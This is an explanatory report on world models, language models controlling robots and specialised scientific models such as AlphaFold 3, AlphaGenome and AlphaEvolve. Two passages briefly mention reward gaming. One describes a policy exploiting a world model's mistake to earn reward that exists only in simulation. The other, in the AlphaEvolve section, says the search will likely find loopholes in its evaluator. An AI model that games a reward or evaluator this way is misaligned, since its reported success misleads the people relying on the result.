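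World Labs' newer model, Atlas, generates images, video and 3D geometry. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a design that combines a language model's step-by-step generation with diffusion and gives every image a position in space. The company announced in September that it was joining the chip maker AMD, and released Atlas more widely in November, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*.

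Nvidia's Cosmos is a family of world models that other developers can adapt. One of its main uses is producing artificial training data for robots, according to Nvidia's guide to this research. A developer can generate a video of a robot doing a task, use another model to infer which movements would have produced each change, and train a policy on the result. Robots differ in their joints and controls, so the latest version, Cosmos 3, converts the commands for each type of robot into a shared format, according to Zhu.

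### Does practice in a world model transfer to reality?

Robot training is the use of world models with the best evidence so far. Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* (2026) describes the usual method, in which people record hundreds of demonstrations on a real robot, train a policy on them, and then test it by running it many times on the same robot. Hardware can break and lighting can change during this process. A world model could replace some of the practice, some of the testing, or both.

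*World-Gymnast* (2026) trained robot policies by reinforcement learning inside a video world model. On one robot set-up, the policies did up to 18 times as well as those trained only to copy demonstrations, and up to twice as well as those trained in a conventional simulator. Both figures are best cases. An 18-fold improvement can also reflect a very weak baseline; a rise from 2% to 36%, for example, would be 18-fold. The comparison with the conventional simulator is more informative because both sets of policies learned through practice.

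World Labs reports more practical results in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), where five policies trained entirely in simulation each ran for an hour on a real robot without human help. One plugged and unplugged cables, and another moved test tubes. As the company says, the policies themselves used no real-world training data, but its engineers built the simulation using recordings of the real robot, objects and task demonstrations. The results are therefore evidence that a robot can work in a particular workplace after training in an accurate copy of it, but not that it could practise in an invented kitchen and then work in any real one.

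World models may be useful for testing even where they are not accurate enough for training. World Labs ran each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on hardware, and found that the versions that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot. *Accelerating robot policy evaluation*, from the video company Runway, compares eight policies and reports a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real scores. A high correlation means that the simulation ranks policies in roughly the right order, but the success rates themselves can still be wrong. A simulator that overstated every rate by 20 percentage points would have a perfect correlation. A high correlation is therefore enough for choosing which policy to try on a real robot, but not for deciding whether that policy is safe to sell. Both results come from companies that sell world models.

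In driving, world models are useful mainly for simulating rare events that engineers can hardly arrange on public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has adapted Genie 3 to generate both camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Waymo (2026) shows a simulation that starts from a real event and continues with generated data as the car avoids a vehicle going the wrong way. Games and virtual worlds are the most visible use of world models, but Google DeepMind also sees them as places to train AI agents. It presented Genie 2 mainly as a source of unlimited environments for agents, and tested its game-playing agent SIMA inside it.

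### Where the models fail

Realistic images are poor evidence of realistic physics. In early 2025, researchers including some at Google DeepMind filmed simple physical events, such as collisions and spilling liquids, and asked video models to continue each clip. The best model scored about 30% on a scale where 100% meant matching the real event as closely as a second recording of it did. Sora made some of the most convincing videos but had the lowest physics score. Today's models are several generations newer, so the score is out of date, but the cause of the gap between visual and physical realism remains. Training on video rewards a model for plausible frames, which it can often produce without getting the forces right.

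Errors also build up, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of getting 100 steps right would be about 37%. The planning loop limits this buildup by checking against reality after every action. Imagined practice has no such check until the policy returns to the real environment. A policy can learn to exploit a mistake, for example by pushing an object in a way that earns a high reward only in the model. Zhu therefore argues that errors in the situations a policy reaches matter more than larger errors elsewhere, and that researchers should judge a world model by the decisions it supports as well as by its accuracy.

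Explicit 3D models have different faults. World Labs warns that generated objects can look correct but have the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through each other, which leads to nonsensical physics. Atlas does well on geometry. In the company's tests, its 3D reconstructions had an average relative error of 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for the best specialised model, but the error rose to 6% on a set of street scenes. These tests measure where surfaces are, not how objects move when a robot touches them.

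### Why the term is disputed

Li's essay of June 2026 complains that "world model" has come to cover a video model that draws beautiful but impossible flames, a language model that improvises a game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion. She proposes sorting the systems by what they output:

- A renderer outputs images for people to look at.
- A simulator outputs the state of the world, including its geometry and physics, in a form that people and programs can use.
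- A planner outputs actions.

The distinction has practical consequences. In Stanford HAI's *Why governing world models is AI's next big policy challenge*, Li gives the example of a new hospital wing, which a renderer can depict beautifully without capturing whether the structure is sound. Some systems, however, do not fit neatly into these categories.

| System | Developer | Main output | Closest category |
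|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | Google DeepMind | Interactive video and sound | Renderer |
| V-JEPA 2 | Meta | Latent representations | None |
| Dreamer | Hafner and colleagues | Latent states and rewards, used to train a policy | Simulator and planner |
| Marble | World Labs | 3D scenes | Renderer and simulator |
| Cosmos | Nvidia | Video and robot training data | Renderer |

V-JEPA 2 is hard to classify. Its representations are useful for planning, but people cannot view them and physics software cannot run on them. The planner category is also a problem because it includes vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies and need not predict the consequences of their actions. Li calls the simulator, the category her own company is trying to lead, the most consequential of the three. She expects the categories to merge eventually, since drawing a cup, predicting how it will fall and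 picking it up all depend on similar knowledge.

A more radical argument would count every language model as a world model. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The environment changes only by adding the chosen token to the end of the text. Language models fit this description, so Dubois concludes that they are a special case of world models and that LeCun is wrong to present the two as opposites.

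The mathematics is correct but proves little, because in this account the transition from one state to the next is always the same trivial step. Everything the language model has learned is in its choice of token, which makes it a policy. A random text generator would also qualify as a world model. Dubois's better evidence comes from experiments on what language models represent internally. Researchers trained one small model, OthelloGPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity with more than 99% accuracy, although it had never been shown a board. The model had learned to represent the state of a simple world because this helped it predict the next move.

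Zhu offers a more useful version of the argument, using the example of training text that records someone's commands to a computer and their results. The model acts as a policy when it predicts a command and as a world model, p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), when it predicts the result, with the same training objective for both. Zhu adds that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions over many steps or after unfamiliar actions. On this view, researchers can measure whether a language model is a good world model.

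### A language model that simulates software

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained language models to predict the results of an agent's actions in software. The team first trained the models on more than 10 million records of agents using software, then taught them to reason about what each action would do, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions. The models cover seven environments, including web search, a command-line terminal and an Android phone, and they represent screens as structured text instead of images. In one example, the model has to simulate a computer with 2 GB of free disk space. If an agent tries to install a large program, the model should show the download finishing and the installation failing for lack of space.

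The team tested the models by comparing 2,170 predictions with the output of the real software. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, scored each prediction for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7 out of 100, only slightly above the 58.3 scored by GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model without this special training. The training made a clearer difference to the Qwen model itself, which had scored 54.7 beforehand. All the models did worst at simulating web search, where the best score was 37.8, because web content changes constantly and a model cannot work it out by reasoning alone.

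Some of what the models learned seems to carry over to other tasks. When the team trained a model with reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone, its terminal score rose by 14.2 points, and its search and software engineering scores each rose by more than 11.

An imperfect simulation was still useful for training. Agents that practised searching in a simulated environment scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents that practised with a live search engine. This is probably because the team could make the simulator return incomplete results, so that an agent had to keep looking, whereas a real search engine often gives the answer straight away. Some agents practised in fictional worlds, where they could not rely on facts they already knew, and their skills carried over to real searches.

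Qwen-AgentWorld functions as a world model, but it has the architecture and main training of a language model. Alibaba applied an existing kind of model to a new domain, whereas Genie's and V-JEPA 2's developers changed what the network learns to predict. Qwen-AgentWorld needs a detailed description of the starting state, such as which programs and files a computer contains. Without one, its predictions are less accurate and agents gain less from practising with it.

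## Do robots need their own models?

A world model predicts what will happen, but a robot also needs a policy to choose its movements. Until 2026 this policy was usually a specialised model trained on robot data. Then general-purpose language models outperformed specialised ones on several tests of picking up, moving and assembling objects. But the language models are still far too slow to keep a legged robot upright, and a single completed task can cost more than $100.

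### How a vision-language-action model works

In April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Google researchers released SayCan, which used a language model to plan a robot's work. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) gives the example of a spill, for which the model could generate a plan to fetch a rag and go to the spill. SayCan chose each step by multiplying the language model's estimate of the probability that the step made sense by a learned estimate of the probability that the robot could carry it out from where it was. Suppose "pick up the rag" scores 0.6 for sense but only 0.1 for feasibility, because the rag is in another room, which gives 0.06. "Go to the cupboard" scores 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 0.27, so the robot goes to the cupboard first.

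SayCan could only choose among skills the robot already had. Turning "pick up the rag" into arm movements was a separate problem that proved harder. In 2023 Google researchers tackled it with RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), trained on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given a camera image and an instruction, RT-2 output the gripper's position and rotation as a sequence of numbers.

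RT-2 produced these numbers as tokens, just as it produced words. Its developers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave each step its own token. If a gripper can move up to 5 cm in either direction, one step is about 0.4 mm. The scheme let the developers keep the language model's design and training method, but it was slow. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second.

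Many newer VLAs add a smaller, faster network that generates the movements. π0 ("pi-zero"), which the start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, works like this:

1. The language model processes the camera images together with the instruction.
2. The action module receives the language model's internal representations and the current positions of the robot's joints.
3. The module generates the next 50 positions together, which is one second of movement at 50 positions a second.
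4. Ordinary control software moves the motors to each position in turn. Partway through, the robot takes new images and the process starts again.

π0's action module learns by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training starts with a recorded sequence of positions, A, and a random sequence of the same length, ε. It mixes them in a random proportion τ between 0 and 1:

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

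The module receives the mixture x along with the images and the instruction. It learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement:

loss = |predicted direction − (A − ε)|²

To control a robot, the module starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the direction it predicts. It generates all the positions together, so the arm moves smoothly and does not pause after every decision. But the robot works from an old image for a fraction of a second. If a cup slips just after the camera takes a picture, the arm carries on as though it still held the cup.

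Physical Intelligence has since extended the series to π0.7. Google DeepMind pairs its Gemini Robotics models with a separate model for reasoning about physical scenes. TechRound's *Robots that understand the world are coming* describes the April 2026 version of that model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, as the layer that works out where objects are and what is likely to happen if the robot touches them. SayCan's division between planning and moving therefore remains, although both parts are now derived from language models.

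Developers have also found cheaper ways to collect robot data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* presents a VLA trained on more than 100,000 hours of manipulation that people recorded with handheld grippers, without needing a robot. By comparison, RT-2's 130,000 demonstrations would total about 1,100 hours if each lasted 30 seconds. Xiaomi reports that its model follows instructions in unfamiliar surroundings without further training and needs little data to learn a new task.

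Specialised models have improved a great deal as their training data has grown. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli et al., 2026) introduced 120 simulated tasks that many developers have since used. On Nvidia's leaderboard for these tasks, the original π0 model succeeded in 6.4% of attempts in the part of the test where it did best. A later specialised model reached 51%. More data is probably one reason, but developers also changed the design of their models over the same period, so the scores do not show how much the data contributed.

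### Anthropic's tests in July 2026

Berman and colleagues at Anthropic ran the kitchen tests with a simulated arm as part of a larger study of 12 general-purpose models. The study also covered a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, and a humanoid, the Unitree G1. The researchers connected the models to the robots in four ways.

| Interface | What the language model does | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
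| Direct control | Chooses each force or movement | The best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks with the arm |
| Programmatic control | Writes a Python program that controls the robot | Several models balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds |
| Reinforcement learning supervision | Designs the reward and trains a new policy | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies for legged robots |
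| Policy control | Directs a policy that somebody else has trained | The best model scored 54 out of 100 on navigation with the Go2 |

Composite scores ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is a normalised average across robots and tasks, so 0.389 does not mean that Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up.

Each model made 200 attempts at the kitchen tasks under direct control, and the best one succeeded 11 times. Newer models reached and grasped the right object more often than older ones, but an attempt could still fail at any later stage. The researchers also gave the models a cursor, a small red cross that the models could move across the gripper camera's image to find out which object it was pointing at and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks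 rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and object outlines contain similar information but hardly helped, so the models apparently needed precise information about one point more than they needed extra detail about the whole scene.

The researchers also let the language models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept it, change it or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than alone, but worse than MolmoAct did without a supervisor. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, fell further below MolmoAct's unsupervised performance than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did, because it overruled good proposals too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, several models had some successes, and Mythos Preview did best.

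A little arithmetic shows why supervision can help in one case and hurt in another. Let p be the VLA's success rate alone, f the share of its failures that the supervisor fixes and b the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils:

change in success rate = (1 − p)f − pb

Suppose the supervisor fixes 20% of failures and spoils 10% of successes. It would lower the success rate of a VLA that succeeds 90% of the time by 7 percentage points, but raise the rate of one that succeeds 6% of the time by about 18. A later result with GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that when Astra vetted the movements proposed by a weak VLA, success rose from 5.83% to 25.83%, with no new data or retraining.

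The team also ran informal trials with a real Go2. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin to the left of the centre mark on its camera view, classified it as out of the way and steered the robot straight into it. The robot caught a leg on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. None of the models could steer the robot through one lap of the office corridors using only its camera.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

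In September 2026, the week after GPT-6 Astra's release, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, showed the model painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. The arm cost about $150, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra chose positions for the gripper, and conventional software calculated the joint movements needed to reach them. After each attempt, Astra compared the result with the reference image and adjusted the next one.

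Painting tolerates small errors. In a more controlled trial, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. Fitting the piece requires accuracy of perhaps a millimetre and some control of force.

Researchers soon ran Astra on standard benchmarks, including *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which combines simulated and real tests of manipulation. Williams reports that Astra briefly ranked first there, ahead of specialised models including Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoAct2. But it was still unreliable. In another team's study, summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026), Astra and π0.5 working together succeeded in 48% of attempts on a subset of RoboDojo.

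The Nvidia study that preceded OpenAI's reorganisation used Yang and colleagues' 120 simulated tasks. An agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts, compared with 51% for the specialised policy. According to 宋, the agent's score depended on Codex, OpenAI's software for writing and running code. When Astra generated the movements directly, it scored 66.3%.

Nvidia also had a more elaborate system called ASPIRE, described in 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). The language model writes a control program for the robot to run, and the system records what the camera recognised, which grasps it considered, the path of the arm and any collisions. If the attempt fails, the language model uses this record to find the fault and revise the program. ASPIRE adds programs that work to a library of skills. With Astra, it succeeded on 99% of 80 simulated tasks in the LIBERO-Pro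 benchmark.

Real robots are harder. In Ember-0, a test run by the robotics company XDOF, a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), six identical workstations can complete all 480 trials in a day, and people then label each stage, fumbled grasp and collision. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% in September, or about 94 successful trials, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% in November, or about 198. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The newer model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI system had done on this test before. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

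In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a test of nine models on a simulated G1. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The scores include partial credit.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Complete successes in 100 attempts |
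|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Loading a dishwasher was much harder. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model's attempt at loading a washing machine ended with any laundry inside.

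Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. Four months earlier, in July, no model could get the same type of humanoid to stand up. Since even the weakest model now has a perfect record, separate software is probably keeping the robot upright, so the result doesn't show that language models have learned to balance.

### Why were the autumn scores so much higher?

Pausing the simulation cannot explain the difference. For the legged robots and simple control problems, Berman and colleagues stopped the simulator while a language model chose its next action, because the robot would otherwise have fallen over before the answer arrived. This made the July scores higher than they would have been in real time. They did not pause it for the robot arm, but the delay mattered less there because objects such as a plate on a counter stay still while the model computes its answer.

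Newer models account for part of the improvement. Ember-0 gives the clearest evidence, since the success rate doubled between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tasks and robots. The interface matters too. In July, the cursor alone raised one model's success rate fivefold, and in Nvidia's study the same model scored 8.5 points higher as a coding agent than when it generated movements directly.

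The kitchen tasks show how well a language model can perform with good robotics software. Berman and colleagues took their tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, and LIBERO-Pro is a variation on it. Scores on this family of tasks rose from 5.5% for Mythos Preview in July to 99% for Astra in the autumn, but the set-ups were very different. Mythos Preview had to choose one small movement after another from camera images. Astra could use software that identified objects, proposed grasps and planned a path, and it could correct its program after a failure. The 99% therefore reflects both the model and the software. Astra's 66.3% on Nvidia's tasks is better evidence of what it could do by choosing movements itself.

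Simulated results also need some caution. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that they often fail to carry over to real deployments. Nvidia, however, reports that its simulated tasks rank policies in much the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots. That comparison predates Astra and covers specialised policies, so it may not apply to a language model that writes code. Ember-0 avoids the problem by using real robots, and the best score there is still below 50%.

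### Too slow to walk

Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested produced only 0.2 to 0.4 a second when they didn't write out any reasoning, so they would have to be about 200 to 400 times faster to balance the robot.

Reasoning makes the gap wider:

| Model | Time per decision | Commands needed in that time |
|---|---|---|
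| July models, no reasoning | 2.5 to 5 seconds | 208 to 415 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, high reasoning | 15 to 60 seconds | 1,245 to 4,980 |
| GPT-6 Astra, in one test | 18.56 seconds | about 1,540 |

A language model could, in principle, do what π0 does and produce many positions at once. This works for an arm above a table but not for balance, because a standing robot behaves like an upside-down pendulum. A small lean grows roughly 2.7-fold every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.7 m, that is every 0.27 seconds, so an uncorrected lean would grow about 10,000-fold in 2.5 seconds. No plan made 2.5 seconds earlier can be accurate enough to prevent this, so the robot has to measure its lean and respond many times a second. According to 机器之心, when one experimenter had Astra directly control a walking quadruped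 at 50 commands a second, the run lasted only five seconds.

A language model can get around the problem by writing a program to control the robot. Writing it can take a minute, but the program then runs on the robot hundreds of times a second without calling the model again. The July models balanced the Go2 this way for nearly two seconds. But the program can only respond to the situations it was written for, and a real floor presents many others.

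### The cost of a finished task

A robot arm can pause while a slow model decides what to do, but the delay may be unacceptable to its owner. 数智前线 reports that Astra took four hours to put a pen in a pen holder, at a cost of $55. It also reports that a robot on a BMW production line has 37 seconds for each loading cycle. At 18.56 seconds per decision, Astra would use all of that time on two decisions.

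Newer models are faster but still expensive. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots. Including failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in model use, or about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. Most of the expense comes from the failures. If the model succeeded nine times in ten at the same price per attempt, a completed task would cost about $13.

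Playground expects something close to this within a year if the recent pace continues. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would complete only about a quarter of the tasks. The optimistic forecast extrapolates from three months of results, and Playground benefits from interest in the subject because it sells robot evaluations. Even $13 is a lot for moving one object, and that excludes the cost of the robot.

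Precise contact was the clearest weakness in September, as the puzzle piece showed. A person fitting a piece into a slot feels it catch and adjusts at once, but a language model that gets an image every few seconds can only try again. This weakness is shrinking. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but in the next three months the leading system's odds of outscoring a rival on them rose 21-fold. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record at fitting the part onto the cart also suggests improvement, though only in simulation. Soft materials are still a problem, despite the T-shirt result, and so are cramped spaces such as a dishwasher rack.

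### Absorption or a division of labour?

Some researchers expect general-purpose models to replace specialised ones. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could be very good at both reasoning and movement. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said in October that his biggest mistake was not believing in AI enough. A GPT model could make Unitree's robot find the palette, change paint and clean a brush, though the company had done no training of its own.

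The main argument for absorption is the breadth of these models. A specialised model usually needs demonstrations and further training for an unfamiliar task. In a single demonstration that used no robot data, Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and Astra succeeded with the robot arm on the first try. Progress since RT-2 also gives some reason to expect faster models. RT-2 initially produced one to three commands a second and needed four chips outside the robot, and within about a year π0 was producing 50 positions a second.

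Others expect a lasting division of labour, in which a general-purpose model plans and a fast policy on the robot controls its movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on a robot, which would need a small onboard model in case the internet connection failed. O'Shei adds that delays and lost connections are unacceptable in industrial settings, and cites the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake, who points out that companies working on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets cannot reproduce.

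Nvidia has not settled on either general-purpose or specialised models for robots. In *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), the company promotes "agentic robotics", in which general-purpose models write the code for robots, but it also introduces a new specialised model, GR00T 2. Another of its models can use about 1,000 times as much past experience as earlier robot policies. Playground finds that specialised models are still improving, but only at the slower rate of the past two years. By late November, language models held the top two places in Playground's index.

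Legged robots seem likely to keep needing a small, fast policy on board. Faster chips may eventually remove the delay in computing each decision, but they cannot stop a network connection from failing. The case is weaker for a fixed laboratory arm, which can stop safely when it loses its connection and often doesn't need to work quickly. A laboratory might accept three minutes per attempt if the alternative is months of collecting demonstrations.

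Absorption may also involve more robot training than the word suggests. Playground compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their coding test results and found a rank correlation of 0.81, as one would expect if controlling a robot depended largely on writing good code. The newest leaders do not fit this pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding skill predicts, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times as high as expected. Gemini 4 Carbon improved on its predecessor at coding by more than Astra did, but its robot rating rose by only 70 points, compared with 317 for Astra.

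Playground believes that the leading labs now train their main models specifically for robots, though its public data is not enough to confirm this. If that is right, robotics still requires dedicated training beyond what improves language models. OpenAI, for instance, would still be paying for robot data, and counting its models would understate its investment in robots.

General-purpose models may also start to produce the fast policies themselves. Astra has already used recordings of a real robot to build a simulation in which other policies could practise. In Anthropic's July tests, language models had up to four hours to train policies for legged robots. Each policy was limited to 200,000 parameters, compared with more than three billion in π0. A policy that small could easily run on a robot, and a lab could have a new one made for each machine without employing a team to develop a robot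 model. So far the method has worked only for simple movements, and none of the policies trained in July could make the humanoid stand up.

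## Do scientific problems need their own models?

Many scientific problems still need their own models. Specialised systems predict protein structures, gene activity and the weather from kinds of data that language models handle poorly. Language models do other scientific work, such as writing programs that software can score and operating the specialised models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that language models had designed proteins that bound their targets in the laboratory.

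### From sequence to structure: AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in May 2024, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. The input can also include DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. The output is three coordinates for every atom except hydrogen.

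The design that Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe has three main stages:

1. Software searches databases for related sequences from other organisms. Two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are often in contact.
2. A network called the Pairformer estimates how each part of the input relates to every other part. For a protein of 300 amino acids, this is a table of 90,000 entries. The Pairformer is a simpler replacement for the Evoformer in AlphaFold 2, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*.
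3. A diffusion model places the atoms. As *Review of AlphaFold 3* explains, it starts with a cloud of atoms and refines their positions step by step.

To train the diffusion model, the developers took a known structure x and added random noise ε, scaled by an amount σ:

x_noisy = x + σε

The network receives x_noisy and the Pairformer's output, and predicts the original structure, x̂. The main part of the loss is the average squared distance between predicted and true atoms, after software has rotated the two structures into alignment:

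loss = average of |x̂ − x|²

At low noise levels, the network learns details such as the distance between neighbouring atoms, while at high levels it has to learn the overall layout.

Most of AlphaFold 3's training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Diffusion models tend to predict false, neat structure in parts of a protein that are naturally loose. The developers therefore added predictions from an older AlphaFold system to the training data. The older system shows such parts as long open loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same.

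The gain was largest for drug-like molecules. In a test on 428 such molecules bound to proteins, AlphaFold 3 placed about 76% within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of the measured position. The conventional program AutoDock Vina placed about 52% that closely, even though it started from the protein's measured structure. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction* also reports that AlphaFold 3 is clearly better than the previous AlphaFold system at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets.

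AlphaFold is now an everyday laboratory tool. *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*, for example, used the free AlphaFold 3 server, which returned results within minutes and allowed 30 predictions a day. A public database holds more than 214 million structures that AlphaFold 2 predicted.

### The effects of mutations: AlphaGenome

About 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Much of the rest influences when and where genes are active, and most of the variants that geneticists have linked to common diseases lie there. Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGenome in June 2025 to predict what these variants do. The model takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and outputs several thousand tracks, each estimating one laboratory measurement along that stretch, such as how much RNA a certain type of cell makes from it.

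The network first detects short patterns of letters. A transformer then passes information between distant parts of the stretch, and the final layers turn the result into tracks, some of which have a value for every letter. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on public measurements of human and mouse cells from large projects such as ENCODE. To estimate what a mutation does, a researcher runs the model twice:

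effect = prediction for the mutated DNA − prediction for the original DNA

One test used mutations from patients with a type of leukaemia. AlphaGenome predicted that these mutations switch on a nearby gene, TAL1, by creating a place where a particular protein can attach. Laboratory work had already found this mechanism.

In Google DeepMind's preprint, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best earlier models on 24 of 26 tests of predicting a variant's effects. Several of those earlier models handled only one kind of measurement, so AlphaGenome is a general model within genetics. By January 2026, nearly 3,000 scientists in 160 countries had used it. It is less reliable when a gene's control region is more than 100,000 DNA letters away, and Google DeepMind did not design it to predict a person's health from their genome.

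### Drugs, weather and materials

Isomorphic Labs announced a drug design engine in February 2026 and reported that it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. The company keeps the engine private. In January, Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, said he expected the company's first clinical trials to begin by the end of the year, so the engine's value to patients is still unknown.

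Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, takes the two latest states of the global atmosphere and uses diffusion to generate the state 12 hours later. Thirty of these steps make a 15-day forecast. GenCast was trained on 40 years of past weather and beat Europe's leading conventional forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. It took eight minutes on one chip, while the conventional forecast took hours on a supercomputer. GenCast still depends on conventional forecasting, because physical models helped to reconstruct the past weather in its training data. Google followed it in November 2025 with WeatherNext 2, which takes less than a minute and supplies forecasts to Google Search.

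Microsoft has released its two main scientific models openly. It trained Aurora on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then trained it further to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclones. MatterGen generates crystal structures with requested properties. Researchers used it to propose materials with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, made one of them and measured 169. The result is promising, but it covers only one compound, and materials scientists need to know how often MatterGen's proposals come this close to the target.

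### Programs that a computer can score: AlphaEvolve

A language model can contribute to science without predicting anything about nature, if separate software can check what it proposes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, searches for better programs in this way:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and gives it a score.
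2. AlphaEvolve selects a good earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with its score and a few other programs for inspiration.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. Weak programs fail quick tests, which saves the expensive tests for promising ones.
5. The database keeps the best programs, including some of different kinds so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. The process then repeats.

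Gemini's weights stay the same throughout. The progress accumulates in the database.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in a neural network. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications by the standard method and 49 by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

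Saving one multiplication matters because a large table can be split into a 4 × 4 table of smaller tables, each of which can be split the same way. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 tables involves five levels of splitting, so it takes about 255 million multiplications (48^5) instead of about 282 million (49^5). That is about 10% fewer, though extra additions and memory use can cancel the gain on a real chip. AlphaEvolve has been more useful in Google's data centres, where it improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

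All this depends on the evaluator. Proof checkers can also serve as evaluators in mathematics, but no program can determine whether a new drug will work in patients. The search is also likely to find any loophole in the evaluator.

### Claude and the specialised tools

Anthropic's protein project also paired a language model with a checker. Claude designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in this way. Specialised models did the first round of checking and laboratories did the second.

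*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a project in which the team gave Claude the targets, a computing budget and a prompt of about 16,000 words, a third of it scientific guidance. Claude chose which part of each target to aim at, installed public design tools, generated candidates and ranked them with structure-prediction models. It returned 30 designs for each target. Two outside laboratories made and tested them without knowing which model had produced which design.

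| Set-up | Designs that bound | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 14 targets together | 22.6% | $50,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 14 targets together | 26.7% | $50,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% | $10,000 per target |

Mythos Preview had the best success rate when it worked on one target at a time. But if it spent its full budget, each binder cost about $950 in computing that way, compared with about $450 when it worked on all the targets together.

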